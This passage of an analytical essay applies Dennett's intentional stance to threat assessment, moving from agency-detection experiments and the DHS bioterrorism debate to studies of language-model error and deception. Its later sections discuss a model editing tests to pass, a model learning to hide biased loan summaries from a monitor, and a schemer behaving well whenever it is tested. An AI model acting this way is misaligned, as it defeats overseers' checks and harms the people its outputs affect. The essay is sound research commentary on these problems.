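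The account is also hard to test because nobody can measure how much false alarms and misses harmed our ancestors. If people assume an agent whenever the probability is above 1%, a miss must have been 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. If they do so only above 10%, it must have been nine times as harmful. Anyone who chooses this ratio after seeing the behaviour can make the inequality fit almost any amount of over-detection.

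Researchers could fine participants for each kind of mistake and see whether this changes how readily they assume an agent. But a sensible person with no inherited bias would also adjust to the fines. It would be better evidence of an inherited bias if people kept assuming too many agents when they knew the probabilities and lost money by it. Walmsley and O'Madagain suggest testing whether people are less suspicious of relatives and more suspicious of outsiders. They might well be, but they could have learned this from experience or from their neighbours' prejudices.

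Morewedge offered a rival explanation for his own results when he told Carnegie Mellon University that people find it more satisfying to blame a bad event on someone else than on themselves. This explains the lost bets as well as the evolutionary account does, without appealing to predators. It explains the results with babies less well, since six-month-olds are unlikely to blame a claw to protect their self-esteem. This gives some support to an early or inherited tendency, but it doesn't show that the consequences of false alarms produced it.

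### A computer and a roulette wheel

Researchers can tell people that they are playing a strategy game against a machine and measure how they treat it. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023) had 41 young men play the prisoner's dilemma against three opponents in turn: a human, a computer and a roulette wheel. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get €2 each, and if both defect, they get €1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets €3 and the other gets nothing.

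The participant always moved first, and the opponent then responded to his choice. In reality, the same program controlled all three opponents. It answered cooperation with cooperation 67% of the time and defection with defection 90% of the time, and it always reciprocated cooperation in at least the first four rounds.

In 30 rounds with each opponent, participants cooperated about 12 times with the human, 13 with the computer and nine with the roulette wheel. The difference between the human and the computer was not statistically significant, but with so few participants the true difference could be around 15% in either direction. Cogoni and colleagues concluded that the men had anthropomorphised the computer but not the wheel.

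A more ordinary explanation is that cooperation is worth trying only if the opponent responds to it. The table compares average winnings per round against the program with those against a real wheel that ignores the player and cooperates half the time.

| Player's choice | Against the program | Against a real wheel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | €1.34 | €1.00 |
| Defect | €1.20 | €2.00 |

Defecting against a wheel that can't react always pays €1 more than cooperating, however often the wheel cooperates, while cooperating with the program pays slightly more than defecting. A participant who thought the computer could react to him but the wheel couldn't therefore had a good reason to treat them differently, even if he didn't think of the computer as human. He would have been wrong about the wheel, which also reacted in this experiment, and each unnecessary defection cost him an average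 of 14 cents.

The participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the human 4.6 for agency, the computer 3.2 and the wheel 1.7. For the capacity to have experiences, they gave the human 4.1 and both machines about 1.2. They also rated the computer as no more human-like than the wheel. So they seem to have seen the computer as making choices but feeling almost nothing, which is how Dennett described taking the intentional stance towards a chess program. Cogoni and colleagues suspect instead that participants gave the ratings they thought were rational, and that their play showed they saw the computer as more human than that. The experiment can't rule this out, but the simpler explanation is that the men's ratings reflected their actual views.

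The order of play also mattered. Men who had just played the wheel cooperated with the computer 61% more often than they had with the wheel. Among men who played the computer before the wheel, the difference was 25% and not statistically significant. A computer may seem more like an agent to someone who has just played against a roulette wheel. But everyone played the human first, so some of the differences could come from practice.

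### When only the belief about the opponent changes

Brain-imaging researchers have also given people identical opponents under different labels. Frith and Singer describe an experiment in which people played rock, paper, scissors inside a scanner. The researchers told them that they were sometimes playing a person and sometimes a computer that followed simple rules based on their last move. During the critical part of the scan, both opponents' moves were in fact random.

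The medial prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain, was more active when players believed they were facing a person. It also becomes active when people read stories or look at cartoons that require them to think about somebody's beliefs. Another group of researchers got a similar result with the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma, where again only the players' belief about the opponent differed.

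Afterwards, all the rock, paper, scissors players said that the two conditions had felt distinctly different. They described the human as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the computer as behaving according to a prior design. Unprompted, they had drawn a distinction very like Dennett's between the intentional stance and the design stance. They felt under more time pressure when playing the computer, so the human didn't simply seem the harder opponent.

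But these players had good reason to use the design stance, since the researchers had told them the computer followed simple rules. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, pointed out that experiments like this one change two things at once, because the opponent is either a human who thinks strategically or a machine that doesn't. Any difference in brain activity could arise because the opponent is human or because it is strategic. Only the second is relevant to Dennett, who thought the intentional stance applies equally well to any rational agent.

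Abu-Akel and colleagues separated the effect of believing an opponent is human from the effect of believing it is choosing its own moves. They told 24 students that they would play rock, paper, scissors against four opponents: a professional player, a person reading moves from a script, an intelligent program that analysed their strategy, and a program that followed a script. In fact, the same random generator produced the moves of all four. The researchers made the supposed humans fail to respond 3% of the time so that they would be more convincing. In interviews afterwards, none of the students doubted what they had been told about their opponents.

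When students believed that their opponent was actively trying to beat them, a network of brain areas associated with thinking about other minds became more active, whether they thought the opponent was a person or a program. Much of this activity overlapped with their brain activity when they read stories about people with false beliefs. Believing that the opponent was human also affected activity, but in a smaller part of the network. Abu-Akel and colleagues suggest that people think about a human opponent's mind by default, even when he is reading from a script and his thoughts don't affect the game.

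Abu-Akel and colleagues found another area, at the front left of the brain, that was more active when students played against the intelligent program or the scripted human than against the other two opponents. Researchers have often linked this area to suppressing distractions, so Abu-Akel and colleagues propose that students were overriding their usual way of treating people and computers. But they reached this explanation after the scans failed to show what they describe as the natural prediction, which was extra activity for the strategic human.

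All of these studies infer what people were thinking from where their brains were active, which is risky. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) warns that activity in the temporoparietal junction, a central part of the network, is not specific to thinking about other minds. Abu-Akel and colleagues' inference is safer because of the overlap with the false-belief stories, though their sample of 24 students is small. The experiments also couldn't show whether the intentional stance helps, because no way of thinking about a random opponent will beat it more than a third of the time.

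### Opponents that think one step ahead

Buergi and colleagues used opponents that a player could learn to beat. Their game was a version of rock, paper, scissors with numbers, and some of their 553 participants played against artificial opponents with three levels of sophistication. A level-0 opponent tends to repeat the moves it has played most often. A level-1 opponent predicts that the player will repeat their most frequent move, and plays the move that beats it. A level-2 opponent predicts that the player will try to beat the opponent's own most frequent move, and plays the move that beats that response.

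The player's best move depends on the opponent's level. Suppose both sides have been playing a lot of paper. A level-0 opponent will probably play paper again, so the player should choose scissors. A level-1 opponent will choose scissors to beat the player's paper, so the player should choose rock. A level-2 opponent expects the player to choose scissors and will play rock, so the player should go back to paper.

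The opponent played at one of three levels of sophistication for 40 rounds and could then change level, and nobody told the participants which level they were facing. In the experiments that measured scores against each level, participants did better than chance against all three, though less well against the more sophisticated ones. More than 95% adapted to some extent, and about 80% adapted successfully to every level. Participants could not tell artificial opponents from human ones when rating how human each seemed, but Buergi and colleagues had adjusted the programs to make them hard to tell apart from people.

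According to game theory, the safest way to play rock, paper, scissors is to choose at random. A player who assumed that his opponent was perfectly rational would expect random choices and have no reason to look for a pattern. These participants won by finding out how their particular opponent fell short of perfect rationality, as Stich's soft line recommends.

Of the experiments, this one comes closest to testing the predictive claim. Buergi and colleagues compared several mathematical models of how participants chose their moves. In the best model, players estimate how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking and revise the estimate after each round. It did better than models in which players repeat moves that have worked, so participants apparently reasoned about their opponents' reasoning. They also won more often than they would have by chance.

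Buergi and colleagues didn't compare people who thought about the opponent's mind with people who had learned to treat the opponent as a mechanism, so the second group might have done just as well. They also built the artificial opponents from a simplified version of their own model, which made reasoning about the opponent's mind particularly suitable. Such reasoning might work less well against something like the Go programs, whose mistakes a human opponent would not expect. And participants never had to work out the opponent's goal, because the rules of the game set it.

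### How people treat a known computer

How people respond to a computer depends heavily on what they believe about it. Players thought of a simple rule-follower as a mechanism, but when they believed a program was studying their strategy, playing against it engaged much the same brain areas as playing against a human expert. When Cogoni and colleagues told participants nothing about how the computer worked, the participants cooperated with it about as much as with a person.

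Even so, people often treat a computer differently from a human opponent. Cogoni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which men whose partner had not returned their cooperation were more willing to cooperate again if the partner was a computer than if it was a human, perhaps because they blamed the computer less. In one of those studies, when the partner had cooperated, players continued to cooperate 80% of the time with a computer and 89% of the time with a human. But in *The Sharing Game*, a study of how people divide resources, it made no difference whether participants thought the other party was a student or a computer.

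The descriptive claim therefore seems right in a limited form. People readily ascribe motives, even to cardboard triangles, and are more inclined to look for an agent after something bad has happened. But adults who know they are dealing with a computer often treat it differently from a person, and how willing they are to see it as a strategic opponent depends partly on whether they think it can respond to what they do.

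## Hazard or opponent: the American bioterrorism risk assessment

In the experiments, misjudging an opponent cost a player a few euros at most. Governments make similar judgements with much more at stake. In the 2000s, two groups of American experts disagreed about whether to predict terrorists' choices from their goals or to give each choice a probability, as an engineer might for the failure of a pump. Because the terrorists were human, neither group questioned whether they had minds.

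### Probabilities for other people's choices

In 2004 a presidential directive told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on defence. DHS completed its first assessment in January 2006. Parnell, Borio and three other scientists who reviewed it describe the method in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). A contractor linked many computer models to estimate the risk from each of 28 biological agents, and ranked the agents by risk.

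The analysts used an event tree, a diagram of the possible sequences of events from a terrorist's decision to attack to the consequences. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, such as the choice of a target. The analysts then multiplied together the probabilities along each path and the harm at its end. For example, if a path has three branches with a probability of 1 in 10 each and ends in 1,000 units of harm, it adds one unit to the expected harm.

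Engineers developed this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for systems such as nuclear reactors. It suits these systems because inspecting some valves doesn't make the others more likely to fail.

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review the method. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), alleged mathematical errors and models too detailed for the available data. More fundamentally, it objected to how the analysts had modelled terrorists. Terrorists watch what the defender does and choose whatever best serves their aims, so the council argued that the probability of a choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". In Dennett's terms, the council wanted DHS to take the intentional stance. Analysts would enter what the attackers want and know, and the model would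 calculate what the attackers are likely to do.

Parnell and colleagues illustrated the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts using the DHS method beforehand would have given small probabilities to the target and the weapon, multiplied them, and dismissed the risk as insignificant. This argument is weak, because a low probability for one particular plot may have been reasonable even though the plot happened, and many unlikely plots can add up to a large risk.

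A better objection is that the attack probabilities stay the same when the defence changes. If a government fortifies one of two sites, an analyst who keeps the old probabilities will count every attack expected at that site as blunted, even though some attackers will have gone to the other site.

The committee suggested three kinds of model that avoid this. The first treats both sides' choices as decisions and leaves the rest to chance. The second has three steps: the defender spends money, the attacker sees the spending and responds, and the defender deals with the attack using what the money bought. The third uses game theory, with some randomness in the consequences. Parnell later helped compare a three-step model with the standard method. According to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, he said that treating an adversary's decisions as hazards can change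 the ranking of risks and may underestimate them.

### The department's reply

In response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) denied that it had ignored the attackers' intelligence. The intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' objectives and decisions before supplying the probabilities. According to DHS, committee member Stephen Pollock had defended this idea at a meeting in 2007.

DHS had a point, because experts can allow for an attacker's intelligence when they estimate a probability. A chess spectator may consider what a player wants and then say that there is a 70% chance she will move her queen. The spectator reached that number by taking the intentional stance, even though it looks like one from a weather forecast. But it applies only to the current position, and the spectator has to think again once the other player moves. Experts likewise need to give a new probability for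 each defence that the government is considering.

DHS also complained that the committee's models assumed that attackers always knew which choices would do the most harm. After a decade of sophisticated modelling, the government couldn't always predict the consequences of an attack, and terrorists were likely to know less. A realistic model would have to use the consequences that attackers expected, and DHS had no data on those. This is a practical version of Stich's objection to assuming perfect rationality. A defender who prepares for a perfect opponent may be unprepared for a mediocre one who does something a perfect opponent wouldn't choose to do.

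A simpler analysis that DHS had run alongside the event tree confirmed 75% to 80% of the event tree's priorities. This gives the ranking some support, but two methods can give similar results for today's risks and both be wrong about what attackers will do after the defence changes. DHS accepted that it should improve its modelling of intelligent adversaries, and it promised in a public statement that later assessments would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations.

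People involved from the start continued the argument in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the DHS approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. Bennett had managed the assessment, and Ezell had reviewed the scholarly literature for the department's reply. They agreed that terrorists may adapt to defences and suggested game theory as an additional tool. But they held that every probability depends on what the forecaster currently knows, and they saw "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and natural or engineered systems.

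Gerald Brown, who had sat on the committee, answered them with Louis Anthony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They imagined a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he chooses the third. The attacks the defender ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, any ranking will prove correct, even one drawn at random.

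A defender could avoid both problems by keeping the ranking secret, so Brown and Cox gave another example in which the attacker never sees it. The attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. If the attack succeeds, the defender loses 100 (scaled down from their figures). The defender can cut this loss by 90% for one plan or by 80% for both. Since B looks better for the attacker, it seems sensible to defend only against B.

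But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. Four times in ten he learns that it wouldn't, and tries A instead. The average savings are then:

- Defending only against B: 0.6 × 90 = 54
- Defending against both: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 80 = 57.6

The difference is small, and it disappears if the attacker learns little from his research. Brown and Cox show that the defender is right to concentrate on B when research can't change the attacker's preference for it. The defender therefore needs to consider both what the attacker wants and what he could find out.

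Ezell and colleagues could reply that a forecaster who knew about this research would include it in his probabilities. That is correct in principle, and the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Brown and Cox object to experts who rely only on their own information without modelling the attacker's, but they say they don't object to expert probabilities as such.

Brown and Cox also cited Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasting as evidence that expert probabilities for such events tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. If so, that also weakens their own approach, which relies on someone judging what the attackers want and know. They recommended choosing the defence with the least bad worst case across all the probabilities that seem possible. They also wanted to shift attention towards making infrastructure such as power grids able to recover from disruption,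 which helps after either an attack or a storm.

### One guard and two sites

A simpler example shows what a defender gains and loses by assuming an opponent. Suppose one of two sites, A or B, will be hit each night, and a guard can protect only one of them. A hit on the guarded site does no damage, while a hit on the unguarded site does 10 units of damage. The threat may be a hazard that strikes A 90% of the time, or an opponent who learns the guard's policy and strikes where the expected damage is greatest. If the guard decides by flipping a coin, the opponent knows about the coin but not how it landed. The table gives the average damage per night.

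| Guard's policy | Against the hazard | Against the opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always guard A | 1 | 10 |
| Flip a coin | 5 | 5 |

Each of these two policies suits one of Wiener's two devils. In a passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, Wiener compared the Manichaean devil to a poker player, who bluffs partly so that his opponents can never be certain he won't. A guard who always stands at A lets his opponent be certain where he will be, and flipping a coin removes that certainty. Wiener called the other devil, nature, "stupid". Nature doesn't exploit a fixed habit, so a guard who flips a coin against it loses four units a night without any benefit.

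If the probability that the threat is an opponent is *p*, always guarding A costs on average:

1 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = 1 + 9*p*

The expected loss from flipping a coin is always 5, so flipping is better than standing still when *p* is greater than 4/9, or about 44%. The false-alarm inequality gives the same threshold, because flipping a coin against a hazard adds 4 to the expected loss and standing still against an opponent adds 5.

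The guard might consider a compromise, such as guarding A on 70% of nights, but this is never the best policy. Let *q* be the share of nights he spends at A. Guarding A less than half the time is worse against both threats, so *q* should be at least one half. The hazard then costs 9 − 8*q* on average, and the opponent, who goes for B, costs 10*q*. Weighting these by their probabilities gives:

9 × (1 − *p*) + (18*p* − 8) × *q*

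When *p* is below 4/9, the bracket in front of *q* is negative, so the guard should make *q* as large as possible by always staying at A. When *p* is above 4/9, the bracket is positive, so he should make *q* as small as possible by flipping the coin. When *p* is exactly 4/9, every *q* from one half upwards is equally good for him.

DHS's complaint about all-knowing attackers also matters here, because an opponent who rarely learns the defender's policy is, in practice, close to a hazard. Suppose that the opponent learns the policy only half the time, and otherwise strikes A as often as the hazard does. The coin is then worth flipping only if *p* is above 8/9. If he learns the policy less than 4/9 of the time, the coin is not worth flipping even if the guard is certain that he faces an opponent.

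The guard can also learn from experience. While he stays at A, the hazard hits B one night in ten and a fully informed opponent hits it every night. By the odds rule from the chess example, a hit on B multiplies the odds that he faces an opponent by ten. If he began by putting the chance of an opponent at 10%, one hit should raise it to about 53%, which is enough to make him start flipping the coin. An opponent could hide by sometimes hitting A, but he would do no damage on those nights.

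These calculations don't depend on whether the opponent is aware of anything. A guard who always stood at A would soon lose close to 10 a night to a simple program that tried both sites and returned to whichever one it had damaged. Weeds can adapt in a similar way when a farmer uses the same herbicide every year, because the plants that survive it produce the next generation. The farmer needs to vary his policy even though no weed has worked it out. By contrast, a soldier with orders to shell a crossroads at noon every day is conscious, but people nearby can treat the shelling as a hazard and cross at one o'clock. They would need to reconsider if his commander started watching the road.

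Assuming an opponent when there isn't one also leads to unnecessary losses. A guard who treats every threat as an opponent will lose 5 a night against a hazard when he should lose only 1. People who readily see motives behind bad events risk making the same mistake. They may spread their defences over everything an enemy could do and leave too little protection against the most likely accident.

### What intent could mean for a machine

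In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer proposed a formula for how nations judge each other:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer multiplied capability by intent, so the threat is zero if either is zero. This works fairly well for governments. Britain has nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities, but few Americans worry about them because they don't think Britain intends to use them that way.

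If intent means a conscious state, a non-conscious machine has none, so the formula gives the absurd result that the machine poses no threat, however capable it is. Even a heat-seeking missile would pose no threat to a pilot. Using "intent" in Dennett's sense would avoid this, but people would then have to agree on when a machine has it. In a discussion of machines in *Progress and Entropy*, Wiener had already called the words "life, purpose, and soul" grossly inadequate for precise scientific thinking.

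A defender can assess a measured tendency instead of intent. This is how often the system does the harmful thing when it has the opportunity. Machines are easier to study this way than governments or terrorist groups, because an engineer can run the same program a thousand times from the same starting point. If it does the harmful thing in five of those runs, its tendency under those conditions is about 0.5%. Even a long series of harmless trials doesn't rule out a harmful tendency, since a machine with a tendency of 1% will get through 300 trials without doing any harm about one time in 20.

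However, a single measured tendency is a fixed probability, so it brings back the weakness that the committee found in the DHS assessment. Brown and Cox have an example of how badly a past record can mislead. In their invented figures, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so a defender would naturally strengthen his defences against A. But skilled attackers had nearly always chosen A:

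| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For both groups, B was about twice as likely to succeed. If better defences against A push the skilled attackers towards B, more attacks will succeed than before. The overall record was accurate, but it described what attackers had done under the old defences. (The figure for skilled attackers using B comes from only 11 attacks, so a real analyst would want more data before relying on it.)

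To avoid this mistake, the defender needs to measure the tendency again under each defence he might use. In the guard example, the hazard hits B on 10% of nights wherever the guard stands. The opponent hits B every night if the guard always stands at A, and never if he always stands at B. A tendency measured under only one policy could fit either threat, but the defender can distinguish them by measuring under both. Researchers can do the same with a language model by changing a safeguard and running the same task again. If the harmful behaviour moves to wherever the safeguard is weakest, they should plan for an adversary, whatever they think about the model's mind.

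## Do language models fail like opponents or like accidents?

An opponent usually pushes towards the same outcome each time, while the outcomes of accidents vary. If brakes fail by chance on a few of a company's lorries each year, the failures will affect different drivers, but a saboteur might target the same driver every time. Someone who watches an AI system fail repeatedly might therefore learn from the pattern what sort of threat it is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried this with language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). Their research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

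### Bias and variance

Suppose that the correct answer to a question is 0 and that two machines each answer it ten times. Machine A answers +3 every time. Machine B answers +3 five times and −3 five times. Statisticians split the error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

A machine's bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one. Its variance is the average squared distance of its answers from that average.

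| | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine A | +3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Machine B | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The machines are equally wrong but need different remedies. Subtracting 3 from every answer corrects machine A completely. Doing the same to machine B turns its answers into 0 and −6, which doubles the average squared error to 18. Averaging several answers from machine B works better, though it would not help machine A. If machine B's answers are independent, the average of four has an expected squared error of 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25.

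Hägele and colleagues measure what they call error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for machine A and 1 for machine B. They associate consistent errors with a system that pursues the wrong goal, and scattered errors with industrial accidents. In a summary on Anthropic's website, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

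Bias is only a rough sign of an opponent, though. Bathroom scales that always read 3 kg too high are as consistent as machine A, but they are a hazard, not an opponent. An opponent who noticed someone subtracting 3 kg would raise the error to 6 kg. As with the guard and the two sites, the defender can tell a hazard from an opponent only by changing the defence.

An opponent can also act inconsistently on purpose, as Wiener's poker player does when he bluffs. Suppose any answer far from 0 does damage, whether it is above or below. Machine B then does the same damage every time, so a researcher who recorded the damage instead of the answers would find the machine perfectly consistent. The test can identify an opponent only if the researcher measures what the opponent is trying to achieve.

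### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested some of the strongest models available in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, along with the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety. They usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

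Multiple-choice answers are not numbers, so Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula that works on probabilities. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one whose choice keeps changing also has variance. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

These models write out their reasoning before answering. On every kind of task, their errors were more scattered when the reasoning was longer or the model took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, and this could have explained the result, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were still more scattered than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected.

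Deliberately giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced the share of error due to variance. Hägele and colleagues also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as the formula predicts, and bias did not change. Averaging is useful for exam questions but less so for a model that acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a database cannot be averaged.

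The results on model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their mistakes became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

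A critic who writes as RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent as models grew or did not change. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the share of error due to variance fell with size on four of five groups of questions. One of the paper's authors replied in a comment on the post that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise. But one of those two was a survey of people's opinions, which did not measure errors. Some people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The summary on Anthropic's website now describes the relationship with size as inconsistent and the result on long tasks as the most robust.

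Even that result may have a cause unrelated to the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can lead to more of the available answers than a short one. If so, long attempts would produce more scattered answers no matter who made them. A defender could still expect scattered errors on similar tasks, but would have less reason to expect them on other kinds of task.

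### What exam mistakes reveal about goals

Most of these experiments can no more reveal a model's aims than a spy's mistakes in a physics exam can reveal which country she works for. When a model gets a science question wrong, it probably lacks the ability to get it right, and there is no reason to think it was aiming at something else. RobertM made this point about the small models in the imitation experiment, whose consistent errors came from a lack of ability rather than a different aim.

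RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away models that scheme against their developers. The author who replied disagreed, saying that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. This is right if the test gives the schemer the chance to do that. But a model that behaved well whenever it was being tested would not reveal its scheming through errors on the benchmark, so the formula would have no such errors to count as bias.

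Hägele and colleagues restrict their conclusion to tasks that reward roughly the right behaviour, as they believe theirs did. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models improve. For example, if a developer rewards a coding model for passing tests and the model learns to edit the tests, a more capable model would do this more reliably. The paper is therefore no reason to worry less about consistent misbehaviour that training encourages.

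Readers can also mistake variance's share of the error for its amount. If a larger model cuts bias² from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, total error falls from 18 to 5, but the share due to variance rises from 50% to 80%. The larger model is more "incoherent" by this measure, even though its answers vary less than the smaller model's. The author who replied to RobertM conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

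Scattered errors can also do a lot of harm. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a response to the blog post that inspired the paper, proposes asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. That seems sensible for estimating the damage, but a defender choosing between correcting a machine and averaging its answers still needs to know whether its errors are scattered or consistently lean in one direction.

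The remedy may also depend on what causes the scatter. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a model may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or have all the information and weigh it badly. The post proposes rerunning failed tasks, first with the forgotten information repeated just before the decision and then with a way for the model to ask for more information. Failures that remained after both changes would probably come from bad weighing, which is the cause most like having a wrong goal. The author expected the changes to eliminate most failures, but had not run the test.

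### Predicting sixteen answers from one belief

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests a claim closer to Dennett's, that an observer who infers a model's beliefs from some of its answers can predict the others.

Nine language models of varying ability judged 500 cases in each of three fields. In the first, they considered patients who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which one player secretly works against the rest, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each model gave 16 answers to every case: a numerical probability, two ratings on a five-point scale, and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

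Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. Suppose that a bet wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point if he isn't. If *p* is the probability that he is, the bet is worth taking when:

2*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/3

The second version of this decision told the model to act if the probability was above 33%. The third told it that missing a werewolf was twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. A model that followed its instructions and acted on a belief about the player would switch from no to yes at the same point in all three versions.

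Smolin and Wilder then gave each case a single hidden number between 0 and 1 to represent the model's degree of belief. They required that a higher number always make a yes more likely. Without that restriction, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour.

The method worked well for the most capable models. Its predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate for types of question, and for whole fields, that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the method. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, which also tended to need a higher probability before taking a bet than before acting on an equivalent instruction. This difference was largely absent in the strongest model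 in the study, GPT-5.6 Terra.

The result is good support for using beliefs to predict what the best models will do, at least in single decisions. It doesn't test the other half of the intentional stance, which is attributing goals. Smolin and Wilder told the models what counted as a good outcome, which deals with Stich's complaint that nobody knows what a creature ought to want. But a defender usually has to work out a machine's goal without being told, and high scores for predicting beliefs don't show that he could.

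### Do the two results conflict?

Hägele and colleagues looked at models' mistakes and found that separate attempts went wrong in different ways. Smolin and Wilder found that models were coherent, but they measured whether all the answers, right or wrong, fitted together. A model could be coherent in this sense and still be wrong, for example if it mistakenly believed that an innocent player was the werewolf and acted on that belief in every bet and vote.

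A further experiment by Smolin and Wilder helps to reconcile the two. For 30 cases in each field, they had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times and give a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when they used answers that followed the same reasoning.

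A model might conclude in one run that a player is probably the werewolf and in another that he probably isn't, and act on its conclusion each time. Its votes would scatter across many runs, and Hägele and colleagues' method would count the errors as variance. But an observer who knew what the model had concluded in a particular run could predict what it would do next. A company that starts a thousand copies of a model on the same task might plan for scattered accidents, while an engineer trying to stop one copy would do better to find out what that copy has concluded.

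This explanation is probably incomplete. Smolin and Wilder tested single decisions, but a model repairing software makes a long series of them, in which small errors can accumulate. Smolin and Wilder also tested some newer and stronger models than those available to Hägele and colleagues. Researchers would need to apply both methods to the same long tasks to find out how coherent a model remains as it works.

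### Deception, habit and role-play

Deception seems to be the clearest sign of an opponent. Establishing it requires knowing both what a model believes and what it is trying to achieve. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. The three Google DeepMind researchers argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive in this sense.

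Much misleading behaviour isn't strategic deception. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, because whining has got it into the garden to play before. Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether the dog has any idea of what its owner believes by watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it goes on whining, it is probably acting from habit, whereas a poker player would stop bluffing an opponent who had seen his cards.

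Language models pose the same problem. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to conceal its bias, or it may have just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

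The applicants lose their loans either way, but the developers' next step depends on whether the model has only a habit or was planning to get past the monitor. If it has only a habit, a new monitor that checks the tone of the summaries should catch it until someone retrains the model. A model that was planning to get past the first monitor might find a way around the new one as soon as it learned about it. Training against the new monitor could also produce a new habit. The model and its training process together would then be adjusting, as the missile and its makers do.

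Role-play makes the evidence even harder to interpret. To get examples of lying, researchers often write a scene for the model to act in. In one, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach beneath the White House, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who probably wrote prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a part, like an actor who says false things on stage without deceiving the audience.

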